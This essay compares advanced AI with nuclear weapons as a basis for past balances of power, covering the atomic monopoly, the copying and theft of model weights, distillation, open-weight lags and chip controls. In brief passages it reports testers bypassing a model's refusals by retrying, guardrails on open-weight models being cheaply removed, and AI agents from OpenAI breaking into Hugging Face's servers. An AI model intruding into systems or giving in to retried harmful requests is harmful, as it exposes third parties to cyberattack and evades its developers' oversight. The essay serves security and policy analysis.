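# How Advanced AI Differs from the Technologies Behind Past Balances of Power

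## The lessons drawn from history and what they assume

A balance of power exists when no state or bloc of states is strong enough to impose its will on all the others. Scholars of international politics classify systems by polarity, the number of actors with first-rank power. A system with one such actor is unipolar, a system with two is bipolar, and a system with several is multipolar. Europe before 1914 was multipolar. The Cold War was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union far more powerful than any other state. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States was the only first-rank power left. Scholars disagree about what to call the present system, largely because they disagree about how close China has come to matching the United States.

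Balancing is how states respond to polarity, the distribution of power among them. They arm, or ally with others, to offset a stronger rival. Kenneth Waltz gave the classic explanation in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000). He started from anarchy, which here means that no authority stands above states to protect them. However decently a dominant power behaves today, weaker states cannot know what it will do later, so they have reason to build up their own strength or look for partners. His examples include Charles V of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler, who each tried to dominate Europe and met this kind of resistance. Waltz thought unipolarity the least durable arrangement, partly because weaker states balance against the dominant power and partly because dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad.

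Waltz acknowledged that his theory predicts a disrupted balance will return but cannot predict when. After Napoleon's defeat and after both world wars, enough great powers remained to form a new balance fairly quickly. Waltz attributed the slow response to American dominance after 1991 to the lack of such powers. This limitation matters for AI because much of the argument there is about timing, specifically whether a leader could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination, before anyone else could respond.

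### The precedents, and why one of them dominates

Writers who reason from history about AI and world order draw on a fairly small number of cases. They use British naval supremacy in the nineteenth century as the example of one state staying ahead for decades in the leading military technology of its day while rivals copied its ships. The Concert of Europe, in which the great powers consulted one another between the defeat of Napoleon and the Crimean War, shows several powers managing a balance by negotiation. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the fleets of the main naval powers. They are a precedent for arms control based on counting weapons, and also for its collapse, since Japan withdrew in the 1930s. These writers also draw on the Cold War, and above all on nuclear weapons.

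The bomb gets most of the attention. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, gave a podcast episode to the question of why AI's leading figures so often choose it as their comparison. People inside AI companies do reach for the period. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, suggested that the closest historical analogue to the present may be the first years of the Cold War, when a range of new technologies forced governments to rethink their security from the ground up. (They also observed that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often moved the balance of power more than any particular weapon has, and their examples include the marine chronometer and the telegraph. That sits a little awkwardly with the choice of analogue.)

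The nuclear analogy is attractive partly because of the stakes. Anyone who believes that a technology could kill a large part of humanity has few other precedents. Another reason is the quality of the thinking that the bomb provoked. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, strategic studies has no other body of thought as rich as nuclear deterrence theory on questions such as mutual vulnerability and managing escalation. The early nuclear period is also a convenient case study, with a precise beginning and end and declassified files. The same essay warns that the vividness of this case can mislead. The effects of Hiroshima were immediate and visible to everybody, whereas even a very powerful AI might take years to change much, because firms and armies would first have to learn to use it.

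### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Its leaders did not expect their monopoly to last. In November 1945 the heads of government of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could in fact have a monopoly of atomic weapons. Truman (1949) recalled that declaration when he told the public that the monopoly was over. He also quoted an earlier judgment that foreign research could catch up with American theoretical knowledge in time.

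In the intervening four years, the American government briefly tried to give the technology away, on conditions. The Baruch Plan, which it put to the United Nations in 1946, would have transferred fissionable raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, but the Soviet Union refused. The bomb remained under state control. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, describes how the wartime army organisation under General Leslie Groves ran the programme until January 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian federal agency, took over.

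The arsenal behind this monopoly was small. The table shows the official count, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1994), alongside the higher figures in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, published in a standard reference work of American historical statistics.

| Year | American weapons, Department of Energy | American weapons, Gartner |
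|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The two series differ in every year, by more than a factor of two in 1947 and 1948, but by either count the United States had only a few dozen bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). Any explanation of why Washington did not turn its monopoly into lasting dominance has to take into account how few bombs it could threaten to use.

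The American nuclear monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Burr (2009) used declassified documents to reconstruct how Washington found out. On 3 September, an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on special filters. Laboratories confirmed that it came from a nuclear explosion, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. American intelligence analysts had not expected one so soon. Three days before the announcement, a CIA office still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. That estimate was off by nearly four years, about as long as the monopoly had lasted.

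Burr credits espionage with saving the Soviet programme a year or two. American superiority lasted much longer than the American monopoly. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. Both governments' behaviour fits the theory of balancing. Moscow had armed to offset the American bomb, and within eight months of the Soviet test a secret American policy paper, NSC 68, was calling for massive military spending to offset the Soviet one.

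### What a frontier AI model is

A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, is a neural network, which turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through many successive layers of arithmetic. The numbers that determine how it does this are the model's weights, which developers set through training. They start with random values, run enormous quantities of text and other data through the network, measure how far its predictions miss, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, they continue with trial and error on tasks where a computer or a person can score the result. Training a frontier model occupies huge numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a set of files. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a single ordinary disk.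 Running the model on new inputs is called inference. A cluster of chips holds the weights in memory and carries out the calculation anew for each request. "Compute" refers to the chips and computing time that training and inference use.

Pruet and colleagues report that developers trained the largest recent models with more than ten billion times as much compute as the largest models of 2010. Since the autumn of 2024, the compute used to run a model has also mattered, because developers found that a model solves harder problems if it can work on them longer before answering. What a model's weights can do therefore depends partly on how much compute their holder can use to run them. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

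### What scholars do with the nuclear comparison

It is fair to ask whether nuclear weapons and AI models have enough in common to support any inference from one to the other. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed the literature with that question in mind. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy papers that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation", then checked the reference lists of what she found. The 43 works she kept were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined to include Cold War strategy. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued only for extending existing law to particular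 military uses of AI.

Works that draw lessons from history fall into four groups, according to the problem they address. The first studies the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed plans for international control. Writers in this group disagree about secrecy. Toby Ord traced how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that even security on that scale would leave rival AI teams close behind the leader. The second group, on international security and strategy, borrows from deterrence theory and models of arms races, though most of these writers decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has uses across the economy and is not a specific weapon. The third proposes international institutions and agreements. The most common model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects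 civilian nuclear facilities, and most analyses that discuss this model also dwell on its limits. The fourth concerns domestic safety regulation and draws on reactor licensing, nuclear liability law and accident reporting.

Scholars who draw the nuclear analogy concede that the two domains differ greatly. Nuclear material is tangible, unlike software. States controlled nuclear research early on, while private firms lead in AI. Verification is harder for AI, progress is faster, and nothing has yet produced a consensus about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz's central finding is that the analogy can still be useful, because much of what scholars do with it requires no close resemblance. The analogy gives them a developed vocabulary for strategic competition, which they can use to say exactly where AI departs from the nuclear pattern. They learn from failures such as the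 Baruch Plan, which Moscow saw as a way to lock in American superiority. The history also makes drastic measures more acceptable to discuss, since serious people proposed in 1946 to put a decisive weapon under international ownership. On this view, scholars also learn something when they find that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

That seems right, though the selection rule biases the result somewhat. A paper that only rejected the comparison between AI and the bomb would have made no recommendation, so it would not have been among the 43. More importantly, the uses that Hatz describes are aids to thinking. A vocabulary or a cautionary tale helps people ask better questions about AI, but neither justifies a forecast. Arguments about AI and the balance of power are full of forecasts, such as that a lead will not last, that rivals will see a breakthrough coming, or that fear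 of retaliation will keep the peace. These forecasts depend on AI resembling the earlier technology in the relevant respects.

### Eight lessons and their conditions

A lesson drawn from history depends on the conditions that produced it. For example, the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, which suggests that technological monopolies are short. That lesson applies to AI only if whatever cut the American monopoly short will also shorten a monopoly on AI. We can test any such lesson by finding the property of the old technology it depends on and checking whether AI has that property.

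Waltz granted that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumed have changed, but he applied this principle with restraint. He considered nuclear weapons the greatest change in the means of fighting in modern history, yet he argued that they left balancing intact, because balancing rests on the absence of any authority above states and nuclear weapons did not create one. By the same reasoning, states without a protector will still have reason to arm and form alliances in a world with advanced AI, but whether they can do so effectively and soon enough depends on the technology.

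The right condition is hard to identify from a single case. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (2008), a reissue of a 1993 article, Waltz attributed the troubled peace of the Cold War to the combination of bipolarity and nuclear weapons. We cannot learn from the Cold War alone how much peace either would have kept without the other. Hatz notes that several of her authors worry about this, including Zaidi and Dafoe, who point out that the sample contains a single case, and Ord, who points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals. The best available remedy is to look for the mechanism by which a given property of the bomb produced a given result. If AI lacks that property, the nuclear record no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true of AI for some other reason.

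Eight lessons of this kind carry much of the weight when people reason from the bomb to AI.

1. Knowing how is not enough. Each new holder of the bomb must make or otherwise obtain fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium without which a nuclear weapon cannot work. Stolen designs saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but it still had to produce its own plutonium. The lesson assumes that the dangerous thing is a scarce physical substance which nobody can copy.

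2. Outsiders can control that material. Suppliers can refuse to sell it and inspectors can account for it, provided that it comes from few places, has no substitute and is hard to hide.

3. A technological monopoly is short. The American one ended once a determined rival with good scientists, heavy industry and spies had done the same work. This assumes that the leader's head start does not also speed up the leader. Having a bomb did not make the next scientific discovery come any faster, and AI that does AI research might.

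4. Governments decide. The American state owned the laboratories, the plutonium and the finished weapons, so that whoever wanted to bargain over the bomb knew whom to talk to.

5. The weapon has no will. The Modern War Institute essay observes that even the doomsday device of Cold War nightmares was a rudimentary object. Nuclear security comes down to controlling people, by means of locks, treaties and chains of command, and that is sufficient only if the weapon itself does nothing of its own accord.

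6. Overwhelming weapons deter more readily than they conquer. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of the American military had so far been to win wars and must from now on be to avert them. His conclusion depends on the victim's ability to strike back, and on the fact that a nuclear weapon offers its owner little except destruction.

7. Rivals can see a breakthrough. A nuclear test in the atmosphere scatters debris that an aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away. Without some physical trace of that sort the American government would have gone on believing in 1953.

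8. A clear line of non-use can hold. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Everyone can tell whether a nuclear weapon has gone off, and a norm against use needs an act of use that is about that easy to recognise.

These lessons come from different years and are not entirely consistent. Outsiders failed to keep fissile material from the Soviet Union in the 1940s, which is a large part of why the monopoly was short. Control worked better after 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only because the superpowers were by then vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons. The lessons also depend on one another, so one difference between the technologies can affect several of them. If a thief could steal the weapon itself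 as easily as its design, control over raw materials would matter less and monopolies would be even shorter.

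## Copying model weights compared with making fissile material

The first lesson is that knowing how to build a bomb is not enough, because it is hard to make plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235.

Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes have very similar chemical and physical properties. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes enrichment as the main barrier to making weapons uranium. A typical power reactor uses fuel that is 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and bomb makers usually want 90 per cent or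 more.

Plutonium barely exists in nature, so states have to make it. They leave uranium in a working reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Then they separate the plutonium from the rest of the fuel, a step called reprocessing. Used fuel is intensely radioactive, so reprocessing requires a heavily shielded chemical plant. The United States developed the process during the Second World War and used some of the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb.

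Inspectors from the IAEA work with a threshold for each material, the significant quantity. The agency's safeguards glossary defines it as the approximate amount "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the uranium-235 in it. In nature that much uranium-235 lies scattered through some three and a half tonnes of uranium, and no plant recovers all of it. The glossary also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal takes 7 to 10 days, material still locked in used fuel takes one to three months, and uranium below 20 per cent takes three to twelve. (These estimates assume that the state has already built every plant it needs and finished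 the rest of the device.)

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating the threshold as the minimum a bomb requires. The IAEA uses it to determine how often inspectors visit. The American Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often on a budget that is already too small. Critics from the Natural Resources Defense Council, writing in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, wanted to cut the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, to roughly one and three kilograms respectively. The dispute matters a good deal for safeguards but hardly affects the comparison with model weights, because by any of these figures a state needs kilograms of a metal that it cannot copy, and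 needs them again for every further bomb.

### What Soviet spies saved

The Soviet bomb programme is close to a natural experiment in having a weapon design without the fissile material. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the Americans tested it. The first Soviet bomb, which closely followed the American design, exploded in August 1949, more than four years after Fuchs had described it.

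The spies mostly saved Soviet physicists the work of figuring out how to build a bomb. The physicists knew from early on that plutonium would work, roughly how to set it off, and which approaches the Americans had tried. The estimate that this saved a year or two is plausible, though nobody can know how long the programme would have taken without Fuchs. The Soviet Union still had to find and mine uranium, build a production reactor in the Urals, which started up only in 1948, and build the plant beside it that separated the plutonium, so the programme spent most of those four years waiting for material.

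Ord's warning about secrecy, which Hatz reports, concerns leaked ideas of this kind. It understates the difference between nuclear weapons and AI, because an AI developer's finished product is a set of files that can be copied, while no spy could have carried the output of the American plutonium works out of the country in his luggage.

### How large the files are

The size of a model's files is its number of parameters (roughly, its weights) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its files total 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, can transfer them in 14 minutes.

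Storing each parameter in two bytes instead of one doubles the file size, while a four-bit format halves it, with some loss of precision. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes in a four-bit format and still takes up about 1.56 terabytes, split across 96 files, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Copying it at the same 10 gigabits a second would take about 21 minutes.

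A copy of a model's weights does everything the original does, and copying leaves the original intact. A state that hands over 8 kilograms of plutonium has 8 kilograms less, and the recipient has enough for perhaps one or two bombs. Anyone with one copy of a model's weights can make a thousand more for the price of the disks to store them.

### Open release

Models spread most freely when their developers publish the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model's full capabilities and can alter it, while the developer loses most of its ability to supervise how the model is used. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives the example of Anthropic, which banned people it found using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this because Claude runs on systems it oversees,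 whereas a developer can't monitor or ban people who run its model on other machines.

Developers can still train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but this is a weak protection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran its cyberattack tests on two leading open-weight models in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards largely failed to hinder the tests. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers tried again a few times until it complied.

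AI companies now routinely publish model weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published those of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b that August, two days before it launched GPT-5, whose weights it kept. On an index of general capability compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, gpt-oss-120b scored about 141 and GPT-5 about 150, so the model OpenAI gave away was distinctly weaker than its best. Moonshot was bolder with Kimi K3, whose weights were due at the end of July 2026. On 23 July, British and American government testers published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from a benchmark on which a model is given a software vulnerability and has to develop a working attack from it. Governments have good reason to run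 such a test before the weights are published, because afterwards the result can inform defences but cannot change who has the model.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter that July asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. An incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, supported their argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it.

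Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Recipients get the trained model without the means to repeat its training. They also need enough chips to run it, and Mozilla's configuration for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more.

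### Theft and the security of weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same files that an open release would have provided, but the developer meant to keep them, and the model may be one that outsiders have never seen. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) ask states to make protecting the most advanced weights a priority, so that they do not reach terrorists and other rogue actors. They treat chips as the AI equivalent of uranium, and weights as information that states must keep secret because they cannot ration it.

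Secrecy protects model weights less well than accounting protects fissile material. If someone diverts plutonium from a plant, the amount the plant received no longer matches the amount it shipped plus the amount it still holds. The IAEA glossary lists ways a state might hide the gap, such as falsifying records, borrowing material from another site during inspections, or replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. Copying weights leaves the owner's files unchanged, so only records of logins and outgoing network traffic could reveal it. For the same reason, nobody can say with confidence how often it has happened.

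The size of the files gives defenders some help. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it described controls on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Slowing an outgoing connection from 10 gigabits to 10 megabits a second would stretch the copying of Mistral Large 4 from 14 minutes to nearly ten days, which gives a security team time to notice. A thief can respond by taking the files in small pieces over a long period. Nuclear inspectors call this tactic protracted diversion, but in their case the thief gets only enough metal for one bomb.

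The usual yardstick for such defences comes from RAND, an American research institute. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five security levels, according to the attackers that each would probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
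| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable cyber powers |

RAND judged that no one could reach the fifth level at the time, and that reaching it would probably require help from government security agencies. Only the upper two levels concern states, so they are the ones that matter for the balance of power.

Outsiders cannot easily place the laboratories on this scale, since a company that described its defences fully would help the people it wants to keep out. Companies mostly disclose their aims. Anthropic's standard of May 2025 was meant to stop most attackers, but it expressly excluded state programmes that target the company in particular, including those that work through a compromised insider such as Fuchs. Anthropic was honest about this limit, but the standard falls short of RAND's fourth level and does not cover a rival great power that targets the company.

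Developers also give outsiders access to frontier models, and those outsiders may have weaker security than the developer. METR, a non-profit that tests these models, disclosed two incidents in 2026, which SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026) summarises. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to a public model and ran up about $600,000 of use in three weeks. METR did not notice at once, partly because its normal use was so heavy. In May other attackers probed its systems for a way to reach frontier models. The March attackers never held the model's weights, so they could use it only while the key worked, whereas no one could have revoked a stolen copy of the weights.

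### Distillation

Through distillation, a company can copy some of the abilities of a rival's model without breaking in or seeing the model's weights. It sends the model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company learns little about anything its questions do not cover. It also needs a capable model to start from and the compute to train it.

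OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six China-based firms as having run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Weld (2026), in *Agencies Warn Of Chinese AI Cos. Targeting US Models*, presents this as the agencies' claim, and the agencies belong to one side in a rivalry. Even if every detail is correct, the claim doesn't establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation and how much from their developers' own work.

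The nuclear age had no equivalent of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs. American laboratories learned a lot from the debris of the first Soviet test, but they could not turn that information into plutonium. Whenever an AI developer sells access to a model, it exposes that model to distillation. The developer can prevent this by keeping the model private, and Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models. A rival with a spy inside the company could still copy the weights.

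### How far behind the downloadable models are

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match the abilities of closed models. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the index scores, Epoch recalculated them many times on resampled data and treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. On this lenient test, the average lag was four months. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

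AISI tested only cyberattack skills and warned against drawing conclusions about anything else. It used 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that require an expert with over ten years' experience. It also used a set of simulated networks that a model has to break into unaided. The attack on one of these, a corporate network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the corporate network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it.

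The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which is based on a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka counted the days from an open-weight model back to the first publicly available closed model with the same score.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
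| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026, via Tom's Hardware | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | General | 177 days |

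Epoch's estimate of the lag grew slightly while AISI's shrank, and they measure different things, so these numbers do not support the common claim that the gap is steadily closing. Most of the known errors make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. Epoch points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and that it cannot score unreleased closed models. *How far behind are open models*, which compared public with private benchmarks, suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so Epoch's four months could be closer to eight. Some other errors make open-weight models look further behind than they are. People who run private tests often reach these models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version, and AISI thinks it slightly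 underestimated the models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

This lag is best understood as the time that a state with no laboratory and no spies would have to wait, whereas a state that stole the newest weights from a leading company would have them immediately. The lag does not measure how fast copies spread from the leader, because Moonshot and Amazon trained these models themselves. It reflects their own research, ideas in general circulation, any distillation that took place, and their decisions to publish the models.

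### What a copy lacks

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons. A state that helps another build nuclear weapons has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders, which intelligence agencies can detect fairly easily. Once a developer has openly released a model, they argue, very little can prevent its spread, and those who obtain it can cheaply remove its guardrails with a little further training. They recommend that governments put less effort into containing AI and more into agreeing on norms for its use.

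Klyman and Piliero are right on the narrow point that the loss of control over copied model weights is permanent, and AISI agrees. The contrast with nuclear material is, if anything, sharper than they make it. The IAEA can end its safeguards on uranium or plutonium that a state has used up or diluted until it is unusable in a weapon, because inspectors can confirm that this has happened. They would have no way to confirm that every copy of a file had been deleted.

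Their argument does not establish that the holder of a copy stays powerful, because copied weights do not improve. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure. By 3 December the lag had grown by the 29 days that had passed, to 93 days. How much this matters depends on the threat. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers may be able to use an old model for years if the hospital does not improve its defences. AISI accordingly treats the lag as time in which defenders can prepare. A balance of power, however, depends on how states compare with one another, and a state whose best model is a copy falls further behind every time the leader produces a better one.

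A group that copies a model's weights would need much more to build a better model itself. The files do not contain the training data, the developer's methods for preparing it, or the tasks and scoring used in the later stages of training. The group would also lack the developer's organisation, including the staff who remember which experiments failed. It could still retrain the copy for its own purposes and use it to train smaller models or do AI research. That research might help the group keep pace if AI becomes good enough at the work.

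In 1945 the Soviet Union knew how to build a bomb but lacked the fissile material. It spent four years building mines, reactors and separation plants, after which it could make as many bombs as its industry allowed without stealing anything further. A state that copies a frontier AI model is in almost the opposite position. It can use the model the same day if it has the chips to run it, but it has not built the means to develop its own. To get its next model, it must steal again, wait for another developer to release one, or start building a laboratory.

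## Chips as the input that can be controlled

The second lesson is that outsiders can control a weapon by controlling the material that goes into it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 was the first to make this argument in full. It was named after Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, but much of the thinking came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield a nuclear explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Whoever controlled all the uranium would therefore control the bomb. The report conceded that the problem would be vastly more difficult if clay or iron would do just as well.

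Geology and commerce also seemed to make uranium easier to control. Rich deposits appeared to occur only under very special geological conditions, which limited the areas to survey, and uranium had few commercial uses at the time. Even so, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) argued against relying on inspection alone. It expressed little hope for a system that left dangerous plants to national agencies bound only by a promise not to make weapons, and proposed that an international authority own or lease every useful deposit.

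Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this scheme to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Under *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the authority would run every plant capable of making dangerous quantities of fissile material, own what the plants produced, and hold the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. This would make inspection much easier, because any such plant run by someone else would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

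Baruch also wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing punishment for violations, because a violator might be able to build a bomb quickly. A country starting from nothing might need several years, but one that seized one of the authority's plants might need 12 months or less. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the whole system was working.

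### Why the plan failed

Goldschmidt, who had been scientific adviser to the French delegation, wrote *A forerunner of the NPT?* forty years after the negotiations. In his account, the two sides could not agree on who should go first. The authority would have begun with an inventory of the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors long before the United States gave up its weapons. Moscow relied on the secrecy of its military and industrial sites as protection against an American atomic attack. The Soviet proposal put disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each government would police itself.

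The UN's atomic energy commission adopted the American principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from going further. The first Soviet reactor had started up less than a week before the vote.

Better terms might not have saved the plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for Moscow, said much later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. This is only Gromyko's recollection, but the programme's early start supports it.

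So the plan failed for political reasons, although the physics behind it was sound. Its assumptions about geology were less reliable. General Groves tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, but the Soviet Union found enough of its own in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany.

### What counting material achieved

In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a more modest plan, in which states would keep their nuclear plants and international inspectors would visit them periodically. Goldschmidt thought this very close to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of two decades later, and it also resembles what the IAEA, founded in 1957, does today. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA cannot punish violators itself. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can refer a violation to the Security Council.

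Within those limits, the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024 and, by its own account, carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 locations. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although many more have the industry to make them. Safeguards don't fully explain this, since alliances and domestic politics also discouraged states from building bombs.

Iran is the hardest recent case. An Iranian opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. By 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was visiting Iranian sites almost daily and had counted 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. It contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in an interview quoted in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* that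 it could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the damaged ones since. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that seventeen months after the strikes, the agency still could not say where Iran's enriched uranium stockpile was. It also did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, which Iran had declared the day before the bombing began, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

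As long as a state allows it, inspectors can count what the state has and inform other governments. This is very useful, but it is much less than the physical control that Acheson and Lilienthal wanted. Anyone who proposes an equivalent for AI should say whether they mean counting or physical control.

### Chips as a measure of AI labour

AI model weights can spread by several routes, but a copy is useless without chips to run it on. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose controlling chips as strictly as enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, officials would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations, and inspectors would verify that old chips had been scrapped.

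The number of chips an actor has limits how many copies of a model it can run. Suppose a model's weights fill 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, as Nvidia's H200 does. Seven chips hold only 987 gigabytes, so each running copy, called an instance, needs at least eight. An actor with 100,000 of these chips can therefore run at most 12,500 instances. The practical number is lower, because eight chips leave only 128 gigabytes for the intermediate results of all tasks in progress. Operators often spread an instance over more chips, partly for this reason.

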